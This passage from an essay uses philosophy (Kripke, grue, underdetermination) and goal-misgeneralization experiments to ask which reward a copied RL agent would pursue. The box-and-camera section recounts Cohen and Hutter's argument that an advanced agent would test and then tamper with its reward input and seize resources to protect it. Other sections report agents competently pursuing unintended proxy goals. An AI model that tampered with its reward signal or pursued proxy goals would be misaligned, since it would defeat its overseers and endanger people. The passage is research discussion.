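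$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever worked out fits both functions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic asks which fact about the person *makes* it true that they meant plus, not how the person *knows* which function they meant. The sceptic grants them a perfect memory and faultless arithmetic, and admits any fact about them as evidence, including facts about their mind.

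Ian Hacking's *On Kripke’s and Goodman’s Uses of ‘Grue’* (1993) quotes a passage in which Kripke notes the resemblance to grue and explains the difference. Goodman asks why we shouldn't predict that grass, which has been grue until now, will stay grue. Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, asks how anyone can rule out that I used to mean grue by "green". If I did, I ought now to call the sky "green" and stop calling grass "green".

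The copied agent's case is closer to Kripke's than to Goodman's. People who disagree about whether emeralds are green or grue disagree about the colour of stones that nobody has dug up yet. But the agents on A and B and the engineers could all agree on the number in each register at every moment, and on how each action would change it, and still disagree about which number "my reward" refers to. A question like Goodman's also arises for anyone who uses the training record to predict what the copy on B will do, because that prediction relies on induction.

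Lewis solves Kripke's puzzle by treating addition as the default. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so a person means it only if something about them supports that reading, such as a decision to tease philosophers by quadding from now on. The same reasoning favors the register criterion over the switching rule, since nothing in training supports the switching rule's extra clause. But it provides no default between the register criterion and the causal criterion, because neither is the other with a clause added.

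Lewis also gives an example similar to Ann's and Ben's identical notes. Fred and Ted each believe they have heard of a pretty town called Castlemaine. Their minds work alike in every relevant respect, but they have heard of different towns at opposite ends of the earth.

At the moment of copying, the agents on A and B differ in one way from Fred and Ted. Fred and Ted have each had contact with their own town, but the agent on B has never received anything from register B, and all its memories of reward come from A. If reference depends on past contact, "my reward" might mean the reward on A when the agent starts up on B, and come to mean the reward on B as the agent gains new experience. None of the four criteria gives that result unless the agent's world model happens to change in the same way.

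### Which ties could more data break?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes between cases in which present evidence cannot decide between two theories and cases in which no possible evidence could. Grue belongs to the temporary kind, because in 2101 someone can look at a newly uncovered emerald and see whether it is green or blue. The standard example of the permanent kind comes from Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction.

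When new data breaks a tie between rival theories, another tie can take its place. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that our warrant for current theories suffers if, for each theory and each body of evidence, there is some rival that nobody has thought of yet and that the evidence confirms equally well. Grue-like rivals recur in a similar way, but it takes no imagination to think of them. Observing the agents after the first copy could eliminate the rule that switches at that point, but it would leave the rules that switch at the second copy or the thousandth. No amount of data will eliminate every such rule, so we have to reject the remaining ones for being less natural.

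Many philosophers of science don't worry about underdetermination until someone produces a serious rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Philip Kitcher for this attitude. It is reasonable in most of science, but it doesn't justify ignoring the problem here, because Orseau has already written out formulas for agents that follow three different definitions.

For the agent's target, meaning what its choices promote, the six pairs of criteria compare as follows:

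| Pair of criteria | What could break the tie | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Register and lineage | Choices after a move from A to B, or after a copy | Temporary |
| Register and causal | Choices by an agent now running on B | Temporary |
| Lineage and causal | Choices while two copies are running | Temporary |
| World-model and register | The same choices, unless the model represents reward as "the number at that location on A" | Temporary or permanent |
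| World-model and causal | The same choices, unless the model represents reward as "the score I get" | Temporary or permanent |
| World-model and lineage | The same choices, unless the model represents reward as "the score of every copy of me" | Temporary or permanent |

The permanent ties all involve the world-model criterion. If the agent's model represents its reward as the number at that location on A, and continues to do so, the world-model criterion and the register criterion lead to the same action in every situation. This holds even if the agent has false beliefs about register A, because it would use the same beliefs under either criterion.

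The two criteria may not be distinct hypotheses. Physicists can describe Newtonian gravity as a field or as a curvature of spacetime, with the same predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports John Norton's argument that these descriptions are one theory in two notations. If we only want to know what the agent's choices promote, the two criteria are also one hypothesis in two notations.

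The two criteria do predict different behavior if someone edits what the agent's model represents as reward. Under the world-model criterion the agent would follow the new representation, and under the register criterion it would keep working for register A. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that a seemingly permanent tie between rival theories may end when scientists build new instruments. A tool that could reliably find and edit an agent's representation of reward would be such an instrument.

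The data can break even the temporary ties only if we assume that the agent's beliefs are reasonable. Suppose the copy on B chooses X, as the register criterion predicts. The causal criterion predicts the same choice if the copy thinks the chance that it is running on B is below one third. More choices, made after the copy has good evidence of where it is, would make the causal explanation strained. They wouldn't refute it, because, as Lewis shows, one can always preserve a perverse account of someone's desires by adding a matching perverse account of their beliefs.

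Another difference is that looking at an emerald doesn't change its colour, but further training can change what the copy pursues. If engineers keep training the copy on B with B's reward, and it comes to pursue B's reward, they may have taught it to do so, and its earlier target could have been something else. To learn what the first stretch of training produced, they would have to watch the copy's choices without updating it.

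If they do this and the copy, knowing where it is, chooses Y a thousand times, we would have strong evidence about its target. We might still not know what it *should* count as its own reward, because that depends on an unresolved argument about Kripke's sceptic. One reply to the sceptic is that to mean plus is just to be disposed to give sums as answers. If that is right, the copy's dispositions settle what "my reward" means for it, and the thousand choices are good evidence of those dispositions.

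The sceptic objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A person who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means plus and gets the answer wrong, so a person's dispositions cannot determine which answer is correct. If the same holds for the agent, the copy on B might choose Y a thousand times by mistake, and all six pairs would remain tied no matter how long anyone watched it.

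## What have agents done when training left their goal undecided?

Researchers can deliberately train an agent where two goals require the same actions, then test it where the goals require different ones. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with neural networks that learned to play simple video games from screen pixels.

### The coin at the end of the level

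In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent that went for the coin would have earned the same rewards as one that simply went right. In the test, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

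The coin did have some influence on the trained agents. An agent that ran right without seeing the coin would still hit it sometimes by chance, but the trained agents missed it less often than that. Placing the coin in random positions in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further.

In another game, the agent is a mouse in a maze and gets its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner. The mice kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer always led to the cheese during training. Training data that distinguishes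 two goals is therefore not always enough to change which one the agent pursues.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent gets a reward for every chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn as a goal because the agent picks up keys more often than it receives rewards.

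### One agent with two stand-ins for the coin

The CoinRun agent consists of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training procedure uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Langosco and colleagues tested the actor and critic separately.

The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been. In all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Training had taught the critic to value the wall and the actor to go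 right, and neither had learned to value the coin.

This matters for the world-model criterion. Someone who inspected the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. A copied agent's internal estimate of reward could be just as poor a guide to that agent's target.

### Competent, but at something else

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the phenomenon as occurring when, in the test situation, a model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A model counts as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour counts as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as achieving that goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, so it fits the notion of a target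 used here.

The definition excludes agents that merely break down. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction by comparing how probable an agent's path is if the agent is trying to reach some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule without one. Laurent Orseau applied this calculation to paths in a small grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a path that got stuck once the starting point had moved, the probability was about 0.07.

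In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. Its inputs included its past rewards. During training, another player, controlled by an expert program, visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a player that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed that player too, even though it kept receiving negative rewards. An agent can thus learn from reward and be able to observe it, yet not pursue it in a new situation.

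Both papers explain why an agent ends up with one goal when another would have fitted its training equally well. Langosco and colleagues say the goal depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. They trained agents with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and saw consistent behaviour. Shah and colleagues attribute the goal to both inductive bias and "random effects", such as a network's random initial weights. Researchers can test whether these random effects can change an agent's goal by training the same agent many times.

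### Yellow gem or red line

In another maze experiment, which researchers later repeated, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it could follow either the colour or the shape. It took the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

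Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test, so its results may not show that such networks prefer colour to shape. The program shrinks each image before the agent receives it, and in the shrunken image the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent therefore often could not see the red line to choose it.

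A later study used a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so the researchers could train more than 1,000. In the basic experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each agent in the same 1,000 mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in 2022, but several had no preference and got through the maze just as well.

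When the researchers made the line in the test green instead of red, many agents went for the green line and others for the yellow gem. All of them had gone through the same training procedure, and most were still competent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to the way computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by its red component, its green component or both. If it relies on green, a green line looks much like the yellow line it was trained to find, and its apparent preference for shape is really a preference for one component of the colour. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and many showed no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the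 variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so something else also plays a part. The researchers could not explain why agents trained on a red line, which shows up in only one of the three grids, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

Among 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one highly competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never see one like it.

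In these experiments the seed sets both the network's initial weights and the training mazes, so the agents did not have exactly the same experience. But no training maze separated the yellow line's colour from its shape, or its red component from its green one, so the differences in experience gave no agent a reason to prefer one of these features over another.

Bias and chance therefore determine the goal together. Bias explains why 100 agents trained with different seeds mostly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Chance explains why the same procedure produced some agents that preferred the green line to the gem and others with the opposite preference. Suppose nine out of ten training runs produced agents that followed the register criterion, and the tenth produced one that followed the causal criterion. Engineers who knew this and had trained a single agent could estimate how likely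 it was to follow each criterion, but could not be sure which one it followed.

One could defend the original claim by counting a network's random initial weights as part of its inductive bias. But the bias would then differ with every training run, and nobody could learn about it by studying the method.

### How training divides the credit

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended the maze experiments to objects with four shapes and three colours. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy further on another object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour it had never seen.

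The agents behaved consistently in these tests. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and in about 90% of new pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the 2022 result. Brown and Young attribute this to their type of network, which processes an image in small patches, but the 2022 agents had the same general type of network, so the direction of the bias must depend on finer details, such as how the objects look to the agent. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each combination, so their results give little evidence about the role of chance.

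They also offer a simple mathematical model of how such preferences form. The value of an object to an agent is the sum of the values of its features, such as "red" and "cross". Training on an object raises its total value to a fixed level V and divides the increase among its features. If we leave out the effects that features can have on one another, the new value of feature i is

$$v_i^{\text{new}}=v_i+\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}\Big(V-\sum_j v_j\Big)$$

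where a_i measures how quickly the network learns to value that feature, and the sums run over the features of the training object.

Suppose V is 5, the network learns about shape four times as fast as about colour, and all feature values start at 0. Training on a red cross then gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. In a test with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent picks the blue cross about 95% of the time. But training only required the two values to add up to 5, so 1 for "cross" and 4 for "red", or 2.5 for each, would have produced the same behaviour on red crosses.

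Now suppose that earlier training had already given "red" a value of 3. Training on red crosses has to add only 2, of which "cross" gets 1.6 and "red" gets 0.4. The agent now values "red" at 3.4 and "cross" at 1.6, and picks the red ring about 86% of the time, although the network and the last stage of training are the same as before. In Brown and Young's agents, values from the first stage likewise persisted after the second, and already valuing one feature kept an agent from learning to value new ones.

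An agent's history can therefore matter as much as its architecture. If something an agent on machine A learned before its main training had made one reading of "my reward" more familiar, training could assign most of the credit for later rewards to that reading.

### Do larger models do the same?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of risks from general-purpose AI, still uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization. Experiments on language models have had more mixed results, partly because they test different things.

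Language models can pick up an unintended goal from examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample conversations about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer in each conversation requested their values before answering. The goal could therefore have been either to request whatever values are needed or to always request something before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?".

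*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the keys and chests. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way through a grid that contained a key but no door. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Nobody had trained the model on this game, so its tendency to collect keys must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the many texts in which keys are worth having.

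Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the question in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using data that left the model's values open. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Valuing either affordable things or American things could explain these preferences. Before this training, one model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for America. After both stages, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The results are averages over four seeds.

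The cheese experiment supports the point about history, since the two models differed only in the documents they had been trained on. But later training can weaken the effects of such documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason using reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that training on documents about a set of principles worked less well for the principles that the documents described without showing a model following them.

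In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built models that contained two policies from the start. A one-billion-parameter model learned to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", about half the time each. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Nothing in this training penalised correct answers to B questions. The model stopped giving them because refusing B questions was part of the Alice policy, which earned more reward on A questions.

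Alice and Bob were not tied in this training, because Alice earned more. But Barzdukas and colleagues also prove what happens, in an idealised model, to policies that are tied. Let w₁ and w₂ be the probabilities with which the model uses two policies that both earn the highest available reward r*, and let R̄ be the average reward over all its policies. Under continuous training,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2}=(w_1-w_2)\,(r^*-\bar R)$$

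If w₁ starts out larger than w₂, the right-hand side is positive as long as the model still sometimes uses a worse policy, so the ratio of w₁ to w₂ keeps growing even though the two policies earn the same reward. Suppose the model begins with two equally good policies at 30% and 20% and a useless one at 50%. By the time training has reduced the useless policy to 1%, the ratio between the other two has grown from 1.5 to nearly 5. Training can therefore turn a small chance lead into a large one. If the two policies embodied the register and causal criteria, training could make the agent rely mainly on one of them, even without any copying and without ever testing the difference between them.

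It is less clear how much chance matters in large models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. After this first stage, called pretraining, all the models fitted their data about equally well. But after the same further training on a new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities left out of that training ranged from 7% to 50%. The seed for this later training usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. The study measured what the models were able to do, so it doesn't show whether chance can also give competent models different goals.

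Two other studies found little variation between training runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated several kinds of post-training with three seeds, and the typical spread in its measure of agreement was 0.012 to 0.076. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to give risky financial advice, which also made it behave worse on unrelated questions. They varied how the size of the updates changed during training, and among runs that fitted the data equally well, none generalized clearly better than the others.

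These findings are compatible. Both studies that found little variation started every run from a pretrained model, and Yang and Park found that most of the chance variation arose during pretraining. Repeated training may therefore produce much the same values if every run starts from the same base model, but may not if each run starts from random weights. Pretraining a frontier model a hundred times to test this would be too expensive.

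### From coins to copies

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the situation in these experiments. It calls training ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. According to a lemma in the paper, such training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended objective in other situations. Under the conditions set out earlier, training on machine A is ambiguous between the four definitions of the agent's own reward, so by the lemma the agent may end up with any of them. The lemma does not give the probability of each.

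The maze agents came from separate training runs, so chance could have given them different goals. The agents on A and B come from a single run and are identical when copied, so any chance effects of training are the same in both. If they then work for different rewards, the cause must be something that changed after the copying, such as their location or what "the score I get" refers to.

The biggest difference is that the agents in these experiments could see both candidate goals during training. The coin and the wall were separate things on the screen, and the yellow line had a colour and a shape in every maze. The networks could therefore develop a response to one or the other, and researchers could detect it before any test by looking at what raised the critic's estimates. An agent on A could not see two separate things corresponding to the register criterion and the causal criterion.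 Training may have favoured one criterion, or it may have left the agent with the vague notion of "the reward" described earlier. In that case, what the copy on B pursues would depend on how it first represents the fact that there are two rewards.

The word "misgeneralization" also presupposes that someone intended a particular goal. The designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to get the coin. Engineers who copy an agent to machine B may want it to work for the reward on B, or for the total, or they may never have thought about it. If they wanted it to work for B's reward and it competently raised the number on A, that would be goal misgeneralization, but the term wouldn't apply if they had no goal in mind.

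None of the experiments described here trains an agent alone, copies it, and then lets the copies choose between their rewards. Such a test needs an agent that knows there are two rewards and can affect both. Brown and Young copied each of their agents eight times, but they trained every copy further in its own mazes, where it could not affect another copy's reward. Højmark and colleagues used two copies of a model, but gave them opposite beliefs about what graders reward in order to compare their behaviour. A copied CoinRun agent could not be used for the test either, because it can only move a character in the game it is connected to.

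## Which definition would a learner's inductive bias favour?

If inductive bias alone decides which definition of its own reward a copied agent follows, the result depends on the kind of learner. An agent that merely repeats what has worked, an ideal reasoner and a neural network all have different biases.

### A learner with no representation of itself

In model-free learning, an agent learns which actions to take without learning to predict the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, on which animals repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. The simplest such agent is a function that takes inputs and returns actions. After copying, the same function runs on machines A and B and returns the same action for the same input. The function doesn't refer to reward, so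 copying can't make such a reference ambiguous.

The wiring then determines what the two agents promote. Suppose training taught the agent to press a green button. If the green buttons on both machines lead to the scoring program on A, both agents raise A's reward, and an observer might conclude that they follow the register criterion. If each button leads to the scoring program on its own machine, they seem to follow the causal criterion. If each button leads to both programs, they seem to follow the lineage criterion. Engineers could switch between these cases by moving a cable, and the agents would keep pressing green. An agent that pursued one of these rewards would change buttons once it learned of the new wiring. None of the three criteria therefore describes the copied function better than the others, and the world-model criterion doesn't apply because there is no world model.

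Further training makes a difference. Suppose the agent keeps an estimate of each action's reward, picks the action with the highest estimate, and then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. In the earlier example, X gave 6 on A and 0 on B, Y gave 0 on A and 5 on B, and Z gave 4 on both. If the agent learned about these actions on A, its estimates are 6 for X, 0 for Y and 4 for Z.

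The copy on B starts with X and gets nothing. After four tries its estimate for X is 3.94, so it switches to Z. Z gives 4 on B, as expected, and the copy never tries Y. It ends up with the action the lineage criterion recommends, although only B's reward has shaped it. If it also occasionally tries actions at random, its estimate for Y passes 4 on the sixteenth try, and from then on it prefers Y.

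The causal criterion thus describes the behaviour that learning eventually produces, provided the agent explores enough and the engineers train each agent on its own machine's reward. But it describes the training process, not a goal. If the engineers had stopped after the fourth try, the copy would have gone on choosing Z.

"Model-free" describes how a network is trained, and a network trained this way may learn more than habits. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) mentions networks in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the outcomes of their actions as a by-product of model-free training. A large enough network might come to represent itself in the same way.

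### Simplicity as program length

An ideal Bayesian learner considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that such a learner should give more weight to shorter programs. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The total weight of some data x, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) writes it, is

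$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|}$$

Here U is a universal machine, meaning a computer or programming language that can run any program, and |p| is the length of program p. The sum includes every program that outputs x. The shortest one's length is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), and m(x) is always within a constant factor of 2^(−K(x)). The shortest programs therefore contribute most of the sum.

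A program that describes an agent and its world could include a clause specifying which number is the agent's own reward. If two programs differ only in this clause, the rest of their length cancels, and the odds between them depend on the lengths of the two clauses. The lengths used here are invented to illustrate the comparison.

Specifying one of about a billion memory locations takes 30 bits. "The input I receive" may take far fewer, because the program already has to generate the agent's inputs. If there are 16 inputs, identifying the reward takes 4 bits. "The sum over my descendants" needs the same 4 bits, plus perhaps 20 for a routine that tracks each act of copying and adds up the rewards. The grue-like switching rule, which follows register A until the first copy and register B afterwards, requires two locations and a condition, which might take 70 bits.

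| Clause | Length | Weight compared with "the input I receive" |
|---|---|---|
| "The input I receive" | 4 bits | 1 |
| "The sum over my descendants" | 24 bits | about 1 in a million |
| "The number at that location on A" | 30 bits | about 1 in 67 million |
| The switching rule | 70 bits | about 1 in 74 billion billion |

The world-model criterion has no length of its own, because it depends on which of these clauses the agent's model contains.

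On these figures, the learner's inductive bias strongly favours the causal criterion, but this depends on what its description of the world already contains. If the description includes a routine for tracking copies, referring to that routine might take only 4 bits, and the odds against the lineage criterion would be 16 to 1 instead of a million to 1. If the description has a short label for register A, the register criterion could be as simple as the causal criterion.

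### A different language, a different ranking

The length of a program depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in the language U. Putting the interpreter in front of any V program lets U run it, and adds only the length of the interpreter, which is constant across programs. The same argument works with U and V swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example, and notes that the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings.

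The choice of language matters a great deal for a gap of 26 bits, because an interpreter for a real programming language is far longer than that. Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that a suitable choice of language can arbitrarily change the relative lengths of any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes one method, which is to take an existing language and add a very short program that stands for a long one.

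The ranking can also change without such a trick. The calculation above used a first-person language, which has a built-in way to refer to the agent's own inputs. Engineers who keep an inventory of a data centre might instead use a language that has names for places but no word for "I". Naming register A in that language still takes 30 bits, but "the input I receive" becomes "the input to the agent at that location", which takes 30 bits for the location and 4 for the input. The register criterion is then 4 bits shorter, which favours it by 16 to 1. The longer phrase still refers to the agent on A, so it would need more bits to refer to a copy on B.

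Muhlstein argues that no language is simpler than the others in an absolute sense, because whichever one we start from makes the rest look complicated. If so, we can't appeal to simplicity to show that the first-person language is the right one.

Defenders of the simplicity prior usually reply, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) does, that predictions depend on the choice of language only when the sequence of data is short. This is reasonable when the data bear on the question. But the programs that contain the register criterion and the causal criterion both reproduce every reward the agent received in training, so a gap of 26 bits between them remains however much of this data accumulates.

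The *Treatise* also recommends giving the learner as much prior knowledge as possible, which makes the choice of language less important. That would help here only if the knowledge favoured one definition of the agent's own reward. For example, facts about computers could shorten all the clauses without showing which is correct.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Defenders appeal to the ideal learner's long-run behaviour to answer the worry that its predictions depend on the choice of language. They appeal to computable approximations to answer the worry that no computer could run it. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour. For an agent's own reward, the long-run defence already fails for the ideal learner.

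### Expecting the other copy to do the same

The simplicity prior affects a learner's predictions about other agents as well as its choice of definition. Meulemans and colleagues study ideal learners that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. A universe that contains similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one that contains dissimilar agents, so these learners expect others like them to behave as they do. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Such a learner cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice.

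The actions X, Y and Z create a similar dilemma if both agents choose and the rewards from their choices are added together. For the copy on B, Y gives 1 more than Z, whatever the agent on A does. But if each agent picks the action best for its own machine, A gets 6 and B gets 5, while each machine gets 8 if both pick Z. An agent that follows the causal criterion and treats its own choice as evidence about the other's will therefore pick Z.

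A simplicity prior could thus lead an agent to adopt the causal criterion but still act as it would under the lineage criterion. The two criteria would again lead to different actions if only the copy on B had a choice. That copy would pick Y, because there would be no matching decision on A.

### The box and the camera

The 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, concerns an agent that can resolve this kind of ambiguity for itself. In the main example, which Cohen and Hutter retell in an article for The Decoder, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so either could determine future rewards.

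Cohen discusses the example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the interview, the hypothesis about the box is called the distal model and the one about the camera is called the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. There could be other hypotheses, such as one about the number the camera sends down the wire.

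To test the two models, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It will receive the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records. Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would use all the energy it could get to protect the camera, and that humanity would not survive this.

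The agent runs the test only if it forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, plans rationally under uncertainty, expects to give up little reward by experimenting, and has no strong inductive bias towards the distal model. Cohen thinks the last condition fails for an agent that only plays chess. "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than a model in which a computer on Earth simulates the game and can be tampered with, so the agent would take the simpler model for granted. For an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, representing the proximal model adds little complexity.

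Cohen says testing is also pointless if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter. Under a simplicity prior, odds of a billion to one correspond to a gap of about 30 bits, close to the 26 bits between the causal and register criteria in the invented example.

One of the interviewers asks whether engineers could insert the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model could accommodate this. If the engineers press a button to cancel a reward, the model becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". This exception makes the model a little longer. Cohen would like to see research on whether many such additions could give an agent a very strong bias against the proximal model. Engineers may therefore be able to partly design an agent's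 inductive bias.

### Can a copied agent run a similar test?

The copy on B can compare the two registers with the reward it receives. As soon as the registers differ, it will find that its reward is the number in register B. This refutes the hypothesis that it always receives the number in register A, just as the sheet of paper refutes the distal model.

It doesn't refute the register criterion, which implies nothing about what the copy will receive. A copy that followed this criterion would conclude that its own reward now goes elsewhere. It doesn't refute the lineage criterion either, because each agent can pursue the total without receiving it.

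The design of Cohen's agent prevents it from drawing such a conclusion. Cohen told Hear This Idea that its algorithm treats the number from the camera as reward. The agent learns from the experiment which physical quantity it will receive as reward, but its designers had already decided that it would maximise whatever it receives. A copy of the agent would pursue the reward on B, and the definition would not depend on inductive bias. (Wei Dai has considered other ways to design a selfish agent.) An agent that acquired its notion of reward in training would learn from the same observation only which signal it now receives.

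### What a trained network can pick up

A neural network has no explicit prior over programs, but it learns some features more readily than others. Ngo and colleagues say that training selects for low error and for various inductive biases, such as a preference for simple goals. Redwood Research adds that widely applicable patterns of thought may be strengthened in more situations. Ngo and colleagues also think a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, but this tendency can't separate the four definitions, because they all matched the reward on every training episode.

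A network can also build a goal only around features available to it. The address of register A is unlikely to appear among the inputs, so the network would first have to learn something about its own hardware. Most episodes, however, contain signs of how well the network is doing. This difference favours the causal criterion over the register criterion.

Inductive bias would favour the lineage criterion least, because there were no descendants during training. Redwood Research argues that circuitry a model never uses in training might atrophy, if it arises at all. It offers this as a reason why training might produce a model that pursues reward for its own sake rather than as a means to a long-term goal. The argument applies equally to a routine for finding descendants, which would have found only the agent itself in every episode.

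Availability may favour signs of success over reward itself. In many training set-ups, the network doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the reward comes only after the action. But the agent can see a message that a test has passed, or the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, while it is still acting. If the network learns to value such signs, each copy will seek them on its own machine and so appear to follow the causal criterion, even though it isn't pursuing reward under any of the four definitions.

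In the model Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents, training on one object raises the value of other objects in proportion to how similarly the network represents them. That similarity may not match what a person would notice. In their experiments, training on one feature sometimes changed the value of another feature that the training object didn't have. If this applies to A and B, a copy should value the signs of success on B almost as much as those on A when the two look alike to it. If they look different and the copy can still see the signs from A, it might work for the reward on A.

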